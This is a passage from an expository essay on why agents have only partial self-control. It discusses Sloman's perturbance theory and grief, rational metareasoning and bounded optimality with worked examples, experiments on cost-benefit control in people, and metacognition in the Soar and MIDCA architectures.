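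Even active perturbance needn't interrupt anything. Simon's theory identified emotion with interruption, but in H-CogAff one motive can draw on executive resources while deliberation continues to pursue another. A man preparing a budget while waiting for medical results may never stop working on it, but he may work more slowly, check each figure three times, or be unable to think beyond the next line.

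Sloman and Croucher compared the condition to thrashing in a computer's operating system. When a computer runs too many programs for its memory, it has to keep moving data between memory and disk. Beyond a certain point it spends most of its time on these transfers and hardly any on the programs. Thrashing is an unintended result of combining useful mechanisms with too many tasks and too few resources. The nursemaid with its threshold at 0.5 similarly spends five-sixths of its time finding out what it should be thinking about.

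The comparison between perturbance and thrashing fits overload better than obsession, because thrashing needs many competing tasks, while one insistent motive can be enough to cause perturbance. Neither state is produced by a dedicated component that an engineer could find and remove.

### From "emotion" to "perturbance" and back

Sloman and Croucher originally called this state "emotion". Beaudoin, in *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*, explains that he coined "perturbance" in 1992 because researchers couldn't agree on what "emotion" meant. Sloman later went back to the older word. His 2001 paper distinguishes primary, secondary and tertiary emotions, which arise from different layers of the architecture. Primary emotions, such as being startled, belong to the reactive layer. Secondary emotions, such as apprehension about a risky plan, need deliberation. Tertiary emotions, Sloman's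 term for perturbance, involve the reflective layer and its loss of control.

Beaudoin strongly disagrees with this change. He argues that emotion researchers now generally treat emotions as short episodes, while grief and infatuation can last for months. The technical term "perturbance" avoids a dispute over whether such long states are emotions. It also limits the theory to explaining why some thoughts are so hard to put aside. An account of "tertiary emotions" sounds like part of a general theory of emotion, and critics have judged it as one.

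### Grief

The most developed application is to bereavement. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) used their architecture to interpret people's accounts of losing someone they loved. They wrote that grief is often "an extended process of cognitive reorganization", in which an attachment structure reacts to news of the death.

An attachment structure is everything that a close relationship has built into an agent, including motives concerning the other person, mechanisms that generate new motives, rules that make them insistent, plans, and habits. Suppose a woman's husband has died. At six o'clock, one of these mechanisms still generates the motive to ring him and ask when he will be home. Because he mattered so much to her, the motive is insistent enough to get through the filter. When she deliberates, she finds that nothing can satisfy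 it. She knows that he is dead, but this knowledge doesn't remove the many separate mechanisms that developed while he was alive.

*Mental Perturbance* suggests two reasons why grief takes over a mourner's mind. The first is that the mourner's attachment structure produces more insistent motives than the limited executive processes can handle. The second is that dismantling this structure takes a lot of thinking about the dead person, which can keep the motives active. If so, a mourner who could suppress every such thought might delay the change that would eventually make the thoughts less frequent.

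Infatuation should show the process in reverse, since an attachment structure is being built. The psychologist Dorothy Tennov, who named this state limerence, quoted a diary that reads, "Every thought winds back to you no matter how hard I try". The writer notices the thoughts and tries to redirect them but fails, so of the four conditions for total control, the writer has monitoring but lacks authority.

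Lloyd, in *Commentary on “Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes”*, gives a much milder case. He was thinking about how to respond to the grief paper while his one-year-old daughter practised opening and closing a cabinet door. The paper made him imagine losing someone he loved, he felt a pang of love for his daughter, and he stopped thinking about the paper. The interruption came from his own deliberation rather than from a noise or danger.

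Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, object that Wright and colleagues reduce grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglect its other possible emotional and motivational functions. The objection is fair, since grief may, for example, bring help from other people, and an account of one mourner's internal processes wouldn't reveal that. But it concerns what grief is for, and mourners could lose control of their attention in the way Wright and colleagues describe even if grief also has social uses.

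Wright and colleagues don't claim that the human mind contains their architecture, and they present it as an early step in a search for better ones. Their case study shows that the theory can account for what mourners report, but another theory might do so equally well.

### What MINDER1 demonstrated

A working program can test whether the proposed parts would produce perturbance when put together, which an interpretation of grief can't do. In *MINDER1*, Wright and Sloman (1997) describe an agent with limited resources in a complex, changing simulated world. The agent implements part of the architecture for processing motives and directing attention. They found that perturbance could emerge from interactions among the agent's components as a state of the whole system.

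This result shows that ordinary mechanisms for handling motives were enough to produce perturbance in at least one running system. That answers the reasonable suspicion that "emergence" was only a word for something the theory couldn't explain. But Sloman and Croucher claimed that robots *will* have such states, and one program in which perturbance can emerge doesn't show that every adequate design would be subject to it. Programmers also choose a simulated agent's speeds, thresholds and workload, and different choices might have prevented perturbance. No single program can settle whether a better design could avoid the problem altogether, because that is partly a question about formal limits.

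### Is emotion a by-product?

Sloman wrote in 1999 that "mechanisms required for intelligence sometimes produce emotions", but he thought it doesn't follow that intelligence requires emotions. Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka call this one of Sloman's "beautiful" theses. Many emotion researchers think it is wrong.

The most detailed criticism of Sloman's layered design is *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, by IBM researchers Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002). They admire the design but argue that it is incomplete, and perhaps unworkable, without a dedicated emotion mechanism. Such a mechanism would coordinate activity across the layers, help the agent respond to new situations and let it acquire goals through learning. Without one, they argue, a designer would have to anticipate every possible conflict between processes and specify a response to each.

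Alvarado and colleagues also cite the neuroscientist Damasio, who had argued that brain injuries which impair emotion also impair judgement. They add psychology experiments in which altering people's emotional state before a task affected their memory, perception and attention. Positive emotion in particular improves problem-solving and learning, and they say that alarms and conflicts over resources don't explain this well. This is their best point, because the perturbance theory is about disruption and barely explains why a good mood should help.

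Another of their charges is weaker, because by-products can have effects. They take Sloman to hold that emotion, as a by-product, has no direct causal role in thought or behaviour. But the heat of a car engine is a by-product of burning fuel, and it can warm the passengers or damage the engine. *Mental Perturbance* explicitly distinguishes function from effect. It calls perturbance "afunctional", meaning that the state has no purpose of its own, and assigns the functions to the mechanisms that produce it. The state still matters a great deal to the agent, because "that which controls executive functions controls the agent".

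Part of the dispute is about what to call emotion. Sloman agrees that an agent like us needs motive generators, filters and alarms. A critic who counts these as emotion mechanisms can say that emotion is essential, while Sloman can deny it because he reserves the word for certain states these mechanisms produce. The philosopher Margaret Boden read the 1996 paper as saying that emotion is essential. In a commentary that Beaudoin reprints in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, she praised its message that emotions, "as controlling and scheduling mechanisms", are essential to any complex intelligent system. Beaudoin quotes her with approval and then concludes that perturbance is "an emergent consequence" of architectures with competing motives and flexible control.

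*Analysis of a model of emotions*, which examines a program called ACRES, notes that theorists who think emotions are useful expect them to arise incidentally, while an agent is busy with another task. At least some theorists who doubt that emotions have functions, including Sloman, expect the same.

Infatuation is the hardest case for the "afunctional" label. *Mental Perturbance* itself suggests that limerence makes mating and attachment more likely, and that visible infatuation may be hard to fake, so it can show a potential partner that the infatuated person is committing their most precious mental resources to them. If so, natural selection may have favoured people who lose control of their attention in this way, which would give the loss of control a function. Beaudoin and his co-authors could reply that selection acted on the mechanisms that build attachments, with perturbance as a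 side effect. But if the signal is convincing because the person can't stop, the loss of control is hard to treat as merely a side effect.

This dispute matters less to the question of control than the critics' tone suggests, because control would still be partial if they were right. If an emotion mechanism guides thought at every level, as Alvarado and colleagues argue, it would influence deliberation continually, and much of that influence would be outside awareness. The reflective layer would then have even less control than Sloman supposed, though its partial control would no longer be an accident of the design.

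Castelfranchi and Miceli also criticise the notions of perturbance and self-control themselves. They argue in the same commentary that an information-processing perspective, as cognitive psychologists usually understand it, is too narrow for understanding human emotions and their role, and narrower than one based on motives. The 2020 restatement partly answers this objection. It makes motives central, defines them in part by their positive or negative evaluations, and criticises research on repetitive thought for leaving them out.

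### How much testing the theory has had

Boden called the account "potentially testable" in 1996, but it has had little direct experimental testing since. Sloman gave a principled reason for this in 2001. Infinitely many architectures could produce any given lifetime of behaviour, so watching an agent from outside cannot determine which one it has. He also thought that researchers who insist on easily tested hypotheses will never arrive at deep explanations, and he pointed to physics, whose deepest theories concern things that are hard to observe.

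The comparison with physics is only partly helpful, because physicists eventually connected their unobservable entities to precise measurements, while the perturbance theory still has few such connections. Sloman proposed extra constraints, such as requiring that evolution could have produced an architecture and that brains could implement it. These exclude some theories but still allow a great many. *Mental Perturbance* acknowledges that a similar theory by the psychologist Agnes Moors has closer links to experiment and prediction, whereas work on perturbance has concentrated on explaining what minds can do.

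In his work on insomnia, Beaudoin proposes that insistent motives delay sleep, partly because they have little competition in bed and partly because tiredness makes them harder to postpone. He therefore developed a technique in which people deliberately imagine a series of unrelated scenes. This is meant to interfere with the insistent motives and imitate the drifting thoughts of someone falling asleep. Researchers can measure whether people who use the technique fall asleep sooner. However, a good result would support the technique more than the architecture, because a simpler theory that any absorbing distraction helps would predict much the same.

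The 2026 restatements add no experiments. Beaudoin now says that perturbance is "not an optional feature of mind", but neither MINDER1 nor the grief study can support a claim that strong. The main evidence for it is still the reasoning from the six premises. That reasoning is enough to show that occasional filter errors are very likely in any agent that meets the premises, but it gives less support to the claim that such an agent must also have motives it can't put aside.

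A more direct test would check the argument's prediction that, under time pressure, anything that reduces pointless interruptions tends to increase the number of important signals missed. Experimenters could give people or programs an absorbing task, add signals that sometimes matter, and vary how many arrive and how much time there is to assess them. If training could nearly eliminate both kinds of error, even for unfamiliar signals and with no extra time, that would cast doubt on the fifth premise. The experimenters would also have to rule out the possibility that the agent could have prevented any remaining interruptions, but that doing so wasn't worth the mental effort.

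## Incomplete self-control as a rational saving of effort

On the economic view of partial control, an agent may do better to leave many of its processes unsupervised, including some that it could control. Suppose the nursemaid's habitual way of assigning nannies to babies wastes a few seconds a day. Reviewing every assignment would remove the waste but take several minutes. On this view, the nursemaid should accept the waste, and anyone who calls this poor self-control is overlooking the time the reviews would take.

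In 1968 I. J. Good suggested that a chess program could control its search by estimating how much its move would improve with further search. He later defined "type II rationality" as maximising expected utility while allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald applied the same idea to game-playing programs, and by 1991 they had developed it into a general theory of metareasoning.

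### The value of computation

The central quantity in the theory is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it, following Russell and Wefald, as the expected improvement in a decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the thinking. If the agent will act straight after a computation c, the formula is:

VOC(c) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ after c] − maxᵢ μᵢ now − cost(c)

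Here μᵢ is the expected worth of option i, and E is the average over the results that the computation might have.

Suppose the nursemaid has a plan for recharging the babies that is worth 10 points. An alternative plan is worth 14 if a certain corridor is clear and 4 if it is blocked, and the two are equally likely. The alternative is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the nursemaid should keep its current plan. But it could work out whether the corridor is clear by going through the nannies' recent reports. It would then get 14 half the time and use the current plan for 10 the other half, for an average of 12, an improvement of 2 points. If the effort of going through the reports takes away 1 point, the nursemaid still gains 1 by doing it. If the effort takes away 3, the nursemaid should keep its current plan without checking.

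Thinking has value in this theory only if it might change what the agent does. If the alternative had been worth either 9 or 1, the nursemaid would have kept its current plan in both cases, so even an inquiry that took very little effort would have been a waste. Monitoring a process is also a waste if the agent would accept the output whatever the monitor found. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz and colleagues, 1989) similarly ties the value of an agent's situation to the stakes and to its best default action, so an agent with good defaults has less to gain from thinking.

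### Judging one step at a time

To use the formula, a program has to estimate the value of each step of its search, which depends on how later steps might use its result. Russell and Wefald avoided this difficulty with the single-step assumption, under which the program values each step as if it were the last before acting. Their program for the board game Othello chose its search steps this way and beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function to judge positions.

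Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption fails when an agent needs several results before it has reason to change its decision. Suppose the nursemaid's alternative is now worth 18 points if the corridor is clear and the charger at the far end works, and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and each check subtracts 1 point. Confirming one condition would raise the alternative's expected worth only to 9, which is still below 10. No single check can therefore change the decision, and a nursemaid that judges one step at a time will do neither. But if it checks the corridor and then, if the corridor is clear, the charger, it will average 12 points before the deduction for checks. It skips the second check half the time, so the deduction averages 1.5 points and it comes out half a point ahead.

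Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, dealt with such cases by treating thinking as a sequential decision problem. At each point the agent either pays c for another computation or stops and takes the option that currently looks best. The results so far make up the state of the problem, and the best policy is the one that maximises

E[maxᵢ μᵢ at stopping − c × N]

where N is the number of computations. They proved that whenever the single-step rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy also continues. The rule can therefore stop too early, but never too late.

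They also proved that the average number of computations under the optimal policy can't exceed the value of knowing everything relevant divided by the penalty for one computation. For the corridor and the charger, full knowledge is worth 2 points and each check deducts 1, so the limit is an average of two checks. The nursemaid averages one and a half.

This limit applies only to the average. In one example, an agent knows that one option succeeds half the time and that another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It simulates the second option to find out which. If successes and failures keep cancelling out, the agent keeps returning to its starting point, with the same reason to continue as before. It can therefore spend more on the decision than it is worth without having made a mistake at any step. This makes stuck searches harder for the reflective layer to detect, because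 a long search isn't necessarily a bad one. The layer has to estimate what the next few steps are likely to add.

Hay and colleagues tested an approximate version on Go. They modified a strong program so that it stopped simulating games when more simulations seemed unlikely to change its move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. At 10,000 simulations a move on a small board, the modified program won up to 64 per cent of games against the standard version. The advantage was greatest with an intermediate number of simulations per move. With too few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little.

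Language models that write out their reasoning before answering face the same stopping problem, since every extra passage takes time and computing power. Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points and each extra page of reasoning loses 2. A page that raises the chance of a correct answer from 80 to 85 per cent is worth writing, because it adds 5 points on average. For a simple sum that the model already gets right 99 per cent of the time, another page could add at most 1 point, so the model should answer at once. But a rule that assessed the reasoning one sentence at a time would often stop too soon, because a single sentence of a long proof rarely changes the answer.

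### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the nursemaid spends 3 points' worth of time working out that an inquiry would gain it 1 point, it has lost 2 points. It could first check whether that calculation is worthwhile, but this would take another calculation, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), note that choosing the best computations is often harder than the problem the agent started with. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that several basic versions of this choice are NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every case exactly and efficiently as the problem grows, unless someone finds an efficient method for NP-hard problems in general. One version, deciding how an agent should divide its thinking among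 several possible actions, is NP-hard even when evaluating each action is extremely simple. Rough methods, like the one in the Othello program, can still do well most of the time.

Russell and Subramanian's answer to the regress is bounded optimality. Instead of asking which computation is best at each moment, they ask which program is best for a given machine:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M

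M is the machine, E is the range of environments the agent may meet, and V is how well the program does in them on average. For example, among all the chess programs that fit into eight megabytes of memory, at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules. Any such program is bounded-optimal, even though it will sometimes play a bad move, because no program on an ordinary computer can find the perfect move every time before its clock runs out.

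In an example from the same paper, an agent can make a decision using any of three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. Running the three in order, and using the best result available at the deadline, is worth 0.25 on average. By the same arithmetic, the 5-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25, while the 7-second one is worth only 0.21, because the deadline usually arrives before it finishes. An agent that always uses the 5-second procedure therefore does better than one that always uses the most accurate, and it doesn't have to work out how long to deliberate.

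This stops the regress for the agent by moving the work to the agent's designer, who still has to find a good program and decide when to stop looking, but only once rather than before every decision. Evolution and learning could find a good program without calculating anything. But a program chosen for its average performance can do badly in an unusual situation. A nursemaid with the best possible program for its machine could still neglect a baby one afternoon, so a single lapse doesn't show that a better design was available.

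### Effort and habit in people

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, apply similar reasoning to the human brain. Their main illustration is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "green" printed in red and have to name the colour of the print. Reading is automatic, so naming the colour takes control. They propose that the brain chooses both what to control and how strongly, by comparing the expected value of possible control signals:

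EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The cost increases with the strength of the signal. In an invented example, weak, medium and strong control give the right answer 90, 96 and 98 per cent of the time, at costs of 1, 3 and 6 points. If a right answer is worth 50 points, medium control is best, with a net value of 45 against 44 for weak and 43 for strong, so the person should accept a 4 per cent error rate. If a right answer is worth 250 points, strong control becomes best, and errors fall to 2 per cent.

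In this model, people can detect that they need more control without knowing the right answer, because it is enough to detect that two responses are active at once. Shenhav and colleagues review considerable evidence that the brain's dorsal anterior cingulate cortex responds to such conflict. They think the same region chooses the control signal, while other regions carry it out. How it might choose the signal is less certain, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (2025) still describes the computational mechanisms as unclear. The economic argument doesn't depend on where in the brain the choice happens.

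Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw argue in *Deciding How To Decide* (2015) that the main cost of control is an opportunity cost. Attention and working memory can serve many purposes but only a few at a time, so using them for one task means giving up what they could have achieved elsewhere. For example, someone paid to keep a hand in icy water has to keep suppressing the urge to pull it out, and so can't give full attention to anything else.

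The same explanation has been applied to habits. A rat that has pressed a lever for food many thousands of times may go on pressing even after the food has been paired with illness and the rat no longer wants it. Long training makes the estimates behind a habit accurate as long as nothing changes, so checking them before each press would rarely have improved the result. On this account, the rat's mistake comes from a policy that usually saves effort.

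Working out these costs and benefits exactly would bring back the regress, so Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on two rough averages:

Net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much better a carefully chosen action does than a typical one. Average reward is how much the agent usually earns in a given time, and it serves as an estimate of the opportunity cost. An agent can learn both from experience. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) likewise proposes that people learn how much reward planning and habit have each earned in a task, then use whichever has done better after subtracting a penalty for planning.

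All of these accounts assume that the capacity for control is scarce. Boureau and colleagues list the reason for this scarcity as an open question. The economic view can explain how an agent should ration a limited reflective layer, but explaining why the layer is so limited requires another theory.

### An experiment with stakes

If people ration control in this way, they should plan more when more is at stake, but only in tasks where planning helps. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017) tested both parts of this prediction in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*.

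In the first experiment, each trial began on one of two screens, and each screen showed a different pair of spaceships. On both screens, one ship flew to a red planet and the other to a second planet. On either planet, the participant collected a reward whose size drifted up and down over the session. After finding a large reward on the red planet, someone who plans will head there next time from either screen, because they know which ships go there. Someone acting from habit will favour only the ship that led to the reward, and will have learned nothing about the other screen. Planning therefore earned more reward. Before each trial, a cue showed whether the reward would count once or five times, and the order was random.

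The second experiment used an older version of the task, in which each ship flew to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet otherwise. Simulations by Kool and colleagues had shown that planning earned no more than habit in this version. If people simply try harder whenever a cue signals more money, they should plan more at high stakes in both experiments.

The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate a weight between 0 (pure habit) and 1 (pure planning). Among the 98 participants in the first experiment, the median weight rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes (p = 0.002). Among the 100 in the second, it rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but individuals varied so much that the effect was not reliable (p = 0.63). The effect of stakes differed significantly between the two experiments (p = 0.014). At high stakes, both groups were more consistent in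 choosing the option they valued more highly, so participants in the second experiment had not ignored the cues.

Because the second median rose, the contrast is less clear than the p-values suggest. However, the first result has held up in a larger sample. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol of decision making* reports that 205 participants planned more on trials worth five times as many points, and that their average performance score rose from 0.18 to 0.31.

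The effort of planning matters too. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018), Kool, Gershman and Cushman kept the rewards the same but made planning harder in some trials by adding an extra stage of choices. As the researchers had predicted, people relied more on habit in those trials.

### Lapses that survive high stakes

The economic view and Sloman's layered account both imply that agents have partial control, but they differ on how higher stakes affect lapses. If an agent tolerates a lapse because preventing it isn't worth the effort, the lapse should become rarer as the stakes rise. In Sloman's account, perturbance, in which motives keep disrupting deliberation despite the reflective layer's efforts, can persist however much is at stake. For example, if a student is lying awake the night before an exam that will decide their career, the exam's importance gives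 them more reason to sleep, but it probably also makes their worries about it more insistent.

A defender of the economic view can answer that controllability is low here. If trying to suppress a worry hardly ever works, the student gains little by trying, and it is rational to stop trying. This may well explain why people give up. But the defender has then conceded that the student couldn't have stopped worrying by trying harder, which is what the layered account was meant to explain. The spaceship experiments can't settle the matter, because their participants were playing for small rewards and had no particular reason to be preoccupied with anything else.

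The economic prediction also requires the stakes to rise in one task relative to others. If every baby in the nursery is in danger, attention to any one of them becomes more valuable, but so does attention to the others, whom the nursemaid would have to neglect.

Higher stakes can also make some errors more common. *Toward a formal theory of proactivity* discusses an experiment by Mäki-Marttunen and colleagues in which participants watched for the letter A followed by the letter X. When A was followed by some other letter, participants responded correctly 92 per cent of the time without rewards, but only 78 per cent of the time when they could earn rewards for fast, correct responses. Preparing for an X after seeing an A helps people respond quickly to the pair, but it makes them more likely to respond incorrectly when another letter appears. A fair test of the economic view therefore has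 to consider the consequences of all of a person's errors, not just count errors of one kind.

To separate the two views, researchers would have to make concentration more valuable without making the distraction stronger. They could recruit people who are waiting for medical results, ask them to check a set of accounts, and vary the payment for accuracy. If higher pay brought their error rate down to that of people without such a worry, this would suggest they had been saving effort. If they tried harder and still made extra errors, that would favour perturbance. Both could be true of the same person, in which case higher pay would remove only some of the extra errors.

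### Can a cost explain any lapse?

A theorist can make almost any lapse look rational by assuming that preventing it would have taken too much effort. If a man checks his phone forty times while writing a report, the theorist can say that ignoring it took more effort than the report was worth to him. If he checks it only twice, the theorist can say that ignoring it was easy. Nobody observes this effort directly, so neither explanation can be proved wrong. Boureau and colleagues admit that in many experiments on human mental effort, estimates of the opportunity cost are "rather quantitatively unconstrained".

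The best reply is to fix the costs before looking at the behaviour they are supposed to explain. *Toward a formal theory of proactivity* does this by fitting a model to each person's accuracy without rewards, then increasing the value assigned to speed and to identifying the A–X pair. The model predicted that accuracy would fall when a letter other than X followed A, as it had. A general rule that higher pay improves performance would have predicted the opposite.

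*Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* gives a second example, using a Stroop task with a time limit. According to its model, larger rewards for correct answers should make people respond faster, and larger penalties for errors should make them more cautious. In two experiments, people responded faster as rewards grew, and more slowly but more accurately as penalties grew. If they had reacted to both incentives in the same way, the result would have counted against the model. These successes mostly concern the direction of a change rather than its size, but they show that a cost-benefit theory can make falsifiable predictions.

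A much simpler process than weighing costs and benefits could also produce the same behaviour. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes a model that adds 1 to a counter each time a person takes an action in a given context, which makes the action more likely next time. As this bias builds up, the person seems to be shifting sensibly from planning to habit. The paper leaves open whether the bias reflects a cost-benefit calculation or only looks like one. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) challenges the evidence for one proposed control mechanism and argues that a model with the wrong assumptions can make people seem to be adjusting their control when they aren't.

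A counter of past actions can't by itself explain the first spaceship experiment, where the stakes changed at random from trial to trial and people adjusted their planning to match. To guard against one kind of modelling error, Kool and colleagues let the stakes affect every parameter in their model, and the effect on planning remained. But the counter is a serious rival explanation in everyday cases such as the man with his phone, who has repeated the same action thousands of times without anyone varying how much he loses by it.

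## Self-regulation without a separate reflective layer

The economic view doesn't explain why the capacity for self-control is so scarce. One possible explanation is that people have no separate capacity for it, and self-regulation is just ordinary thinking about oneself. Checking one's own reasoning would then use the same memory, attention and inference as planning a journey, so a person couldn't do much of both at once.

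### A skill assembled from other abilities

Fletcher and Carruthers defend this view of human reasoning. They argue that learned strategies, which draw on mechanisms that exist for other purposes, roughly reproduce what an adaptive system for metacognition would do. Their opponents propose that people do have such a system, which evolved to monitor and control thought.

The Brains Blog's *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)* gives an example of how this could work, in which Jane attempts a reasoning puzzle called the Wason selection task. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other, and Jane must turn over only the cards that could show whether this is true. Like most people, she first thinks that the A is enough. But she has a habit of pausing over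 such problems, which gives her time to remember something relevant. She tells herself that she once took a logic course and asks herself what it taught. This prompts a second search of her memory, and she recalls that she should look for a case where the first part of the rule is true and the second part false. She now sees that she must also turn over the 7, because an A on its other side would break the rule.

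Jane corrected her own reasoning without any mechanism dedicated to inspecting it. She needed a habit of pausing, a searchable memory, inner speech and a rule she had learned from a teacher. If she hadn't been taught the rule, the same pause might have produced nothing. People can also learn bad strategies. The post points out that some cultures have taught people to make decisions by consulting chicken entrails.

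As supporting evidence, the post cites research by Stanovich and others, who argue that three factors explain why some people reason better than others: fluid intelligence, which the post attributes to working memory; a disposition to reflect; and "mindware", the norms and procedures of reasoning a person has learned. The post uses this finding to argue against a special workspace for conscious thoughts. It also bears on whether there is a dedicated self-monitor, since we might expect the monitor's quality to appear as a fourth factor. Experiments on reasoning problems are consistent with the three factors. Rushing people clearly worsens their answers, encouraging them to slow down helps a little at most, and knowing a suitable rule has a separate effect.

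However, studying differences between people can only reveal mechanisms that vary. If everyone had an equally good self-monitor, it wouldn't appear among the factors, just as a study of differences in reading speed might not mention that all the readers have eyes.

The view also needs an account of how people find out what they are thinking. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, proposes that all our knowledge of beliefs, decisions and similar states, our own or other people's, comes from a single "mindreading" faculty. A nursemaid built this way would discover that its planner was stuck in much the same way as it would for a colleague, by interpreting signs such as muttering the same plan to itself four times. Sloman's reflective layer, by contrast, has its own inner perception.

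Studies of patients provide evidence on both sides. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, report that brain damage can make people worse at judging their own performance without affecting the performance itself. They conclude that the brain probably keeps at least some separate representation for such judgements. But they also describe research on patients with Alzheimer's disease, brain injury or schizophrenia, in which insight into one aspect of an illness didn't necessarily predict insight into another. A collection of abilities explains that pattern more easily than a single monitor.

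Evolution and learning may both have contributed to human metacognition. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020) allows that infants may inherit a basic, implicit capacity for it, but argues that what people learn from one another matters most. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014) suggests that the more deliberate kind helps people coordinate with each other, and perhaps evolved for that. If so, natural selection shaped it for purposes such as telling a partner how sure you are, and someone trying to stop worrying would be using it for something it didn't evolve to do.

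If self-regulation is a learned skill, teaching should improve it. Alpert (2021), in *Rethinking Thinking About Thinking*, argues that the studies don't establish this, though many educators believe it. Students who receive metacognitive training often also receive explicit knowledge of the subject, which could explain their better results. This is a more serious problem for the idea of one general skill than for Fletcher and Carruthers's idea of a collection of strategies, many of which might work in only one subject, like Jane's rule from her logic course.

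A learned skill can still have levels. In *The skill of self-control*, Bermúdez (2021) draws on hierarchical models of bodily skills and treats the ability to monitor and manage strategies while using them as a crucial part of self-control. So even good evidence that self-control is learned wouldn't show that the mind has no level above the rest.

### Impasses in Soar

Working programs can show whether shared machinery is enough for at least some self-regulation. Soar, a long-established architecture for general problem-solving, stores its knowledge of how to act as rules. These rules test the contents of working memory, which temporarily holds information about the agent's situation and goals. According to *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025), when this knowledge fails to settle on an action, Soar adds a structure called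 a substate to working memory to record the reason for the impasse. Resolving the impasse becomes a subgoal, and the agent works on it with the same rules and memories it was already using.

For example, a chess-playing agent may run out of memorised opening moves and have no rule that picks a single next move. In the substate, it tries the available moves on internal copies of the position, compares the results and chooses one, which ends the impasse. Soar can learn from the result, so a similar position may not cause an impasse next time.

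This arrangement needs no supervisor to decide when to reflect, because reflection starts whenever ordinary processing can't continue. But some faulty processes can continue indefinitely. A nursemaid looking for a fourth place in a full infirmary can always try another arrangement of the beds, so it may search all afternoon without reaching an impasse. To catch this, it would need a record of the time in working memory and a rule that uses it to test how long the search has lasted.

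### Reasoning about oneself in working memory

Laird and colleagues propose a general way to make such information available. They start from the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract description of what Soar and several other architectures share. In each cycle, the agent's procedural memory, which holds its knowledge of how to act, selects a single action based on the contents of working memory. The proposal leaves this cycle unchanged. An agent engages in metacognition when it reasons with information about its own processing.

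The agent still needs three additions. The first is a set of buffers in working memory that show the state of each module, such as whether an attempt to remember something has failed. The second is an episodic memory, which lets the agent reconstruct how it reached an earlier decision. The third is a way to represent past or imagined situations so that the agent can apply its normal knowledge to them without mistaking them for the present. Sloman's encapsulation addresses much the same problem.

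One of their examples is a one-armed robot that has to put leftovers in a refrigerator. For each item, it opens the door, fetches the item, puts it inside and closes the door. When it has finished, its instructor tells it to improve. The robot then goes through the following steps:

1. The instructor's comment triggers knowledge that calls for a review of the job.
2. The robot retrieves a record of what it did from episodic memory into working memory.
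3. It analyses the record with knowledge it already has, and finds that it keeps closing the door and then immediately opening it again, which returns it to exactly the same situation.
4. It imagines having just stored an item while others are still waiting, and suppresses the action of closing the door.
5. Its ordinary learning mechanism stores this change for similar situations in future.
6. It removes the instructor's comment from working memory and returns to its normal activities.

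With five containers, the robot would previously have opened and closed the door five times. It now needs to do so only once.

The robot did all this without a separate supervising module, but its control was limited. It didn't notice the waste until someone else complained, and it corrected its method only after finishing the job. It also couldn't search its long-term memory for the knowledge that made it close the door, because under the proposal an agent can reason only about what is in working memory. Laird and colleagues accept this limit, which rules out "omniscient metareasoning", in exchange for efficiency. Their design therefore gives up full coverage, one of the four conditions for total control.

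An agent that can't inspect its memories directly must sometimes guess what is in them. In another of their examples, an agent playing the word game Wordle thinks of "tripe". Its buffers mark the word as uncommon but very familiar, so the agent infers that it was probably the answer to an earlier puzzle and rejects it. The inference is sensible, but it would be wrong if the word were familiar only because the agent had just been reading about offal. People face a similar difficulty. According to Ackerman and Thompson (2017), they regulate their mental effort by feelings of certainty, which rest on cues that aren't always reliable.

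The proposal reports no experiments and does not specify much of the knowledge that an agent would need for human-like metacognition. The robot's review succeeds because the robot already knows how to analyse a record of its own behaviour. Acquiring that knowledge may be most of the difficulty.

### MIDCA's second cycle

By contrast, MIDCA (Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture) uses a separate metacognitive cycle to regulate its cognitive cycle. In the six phases of the cognitive cycle, the agent perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, evaluates whether its goals are still relevant, commits to a goal, plans and acts. The metacognitive cycle has similar phases, but it perceives and acts on the cognitive cycle instead of the world. It gets its information from a trace, a record of each cognitive phase's inputs and outputs.

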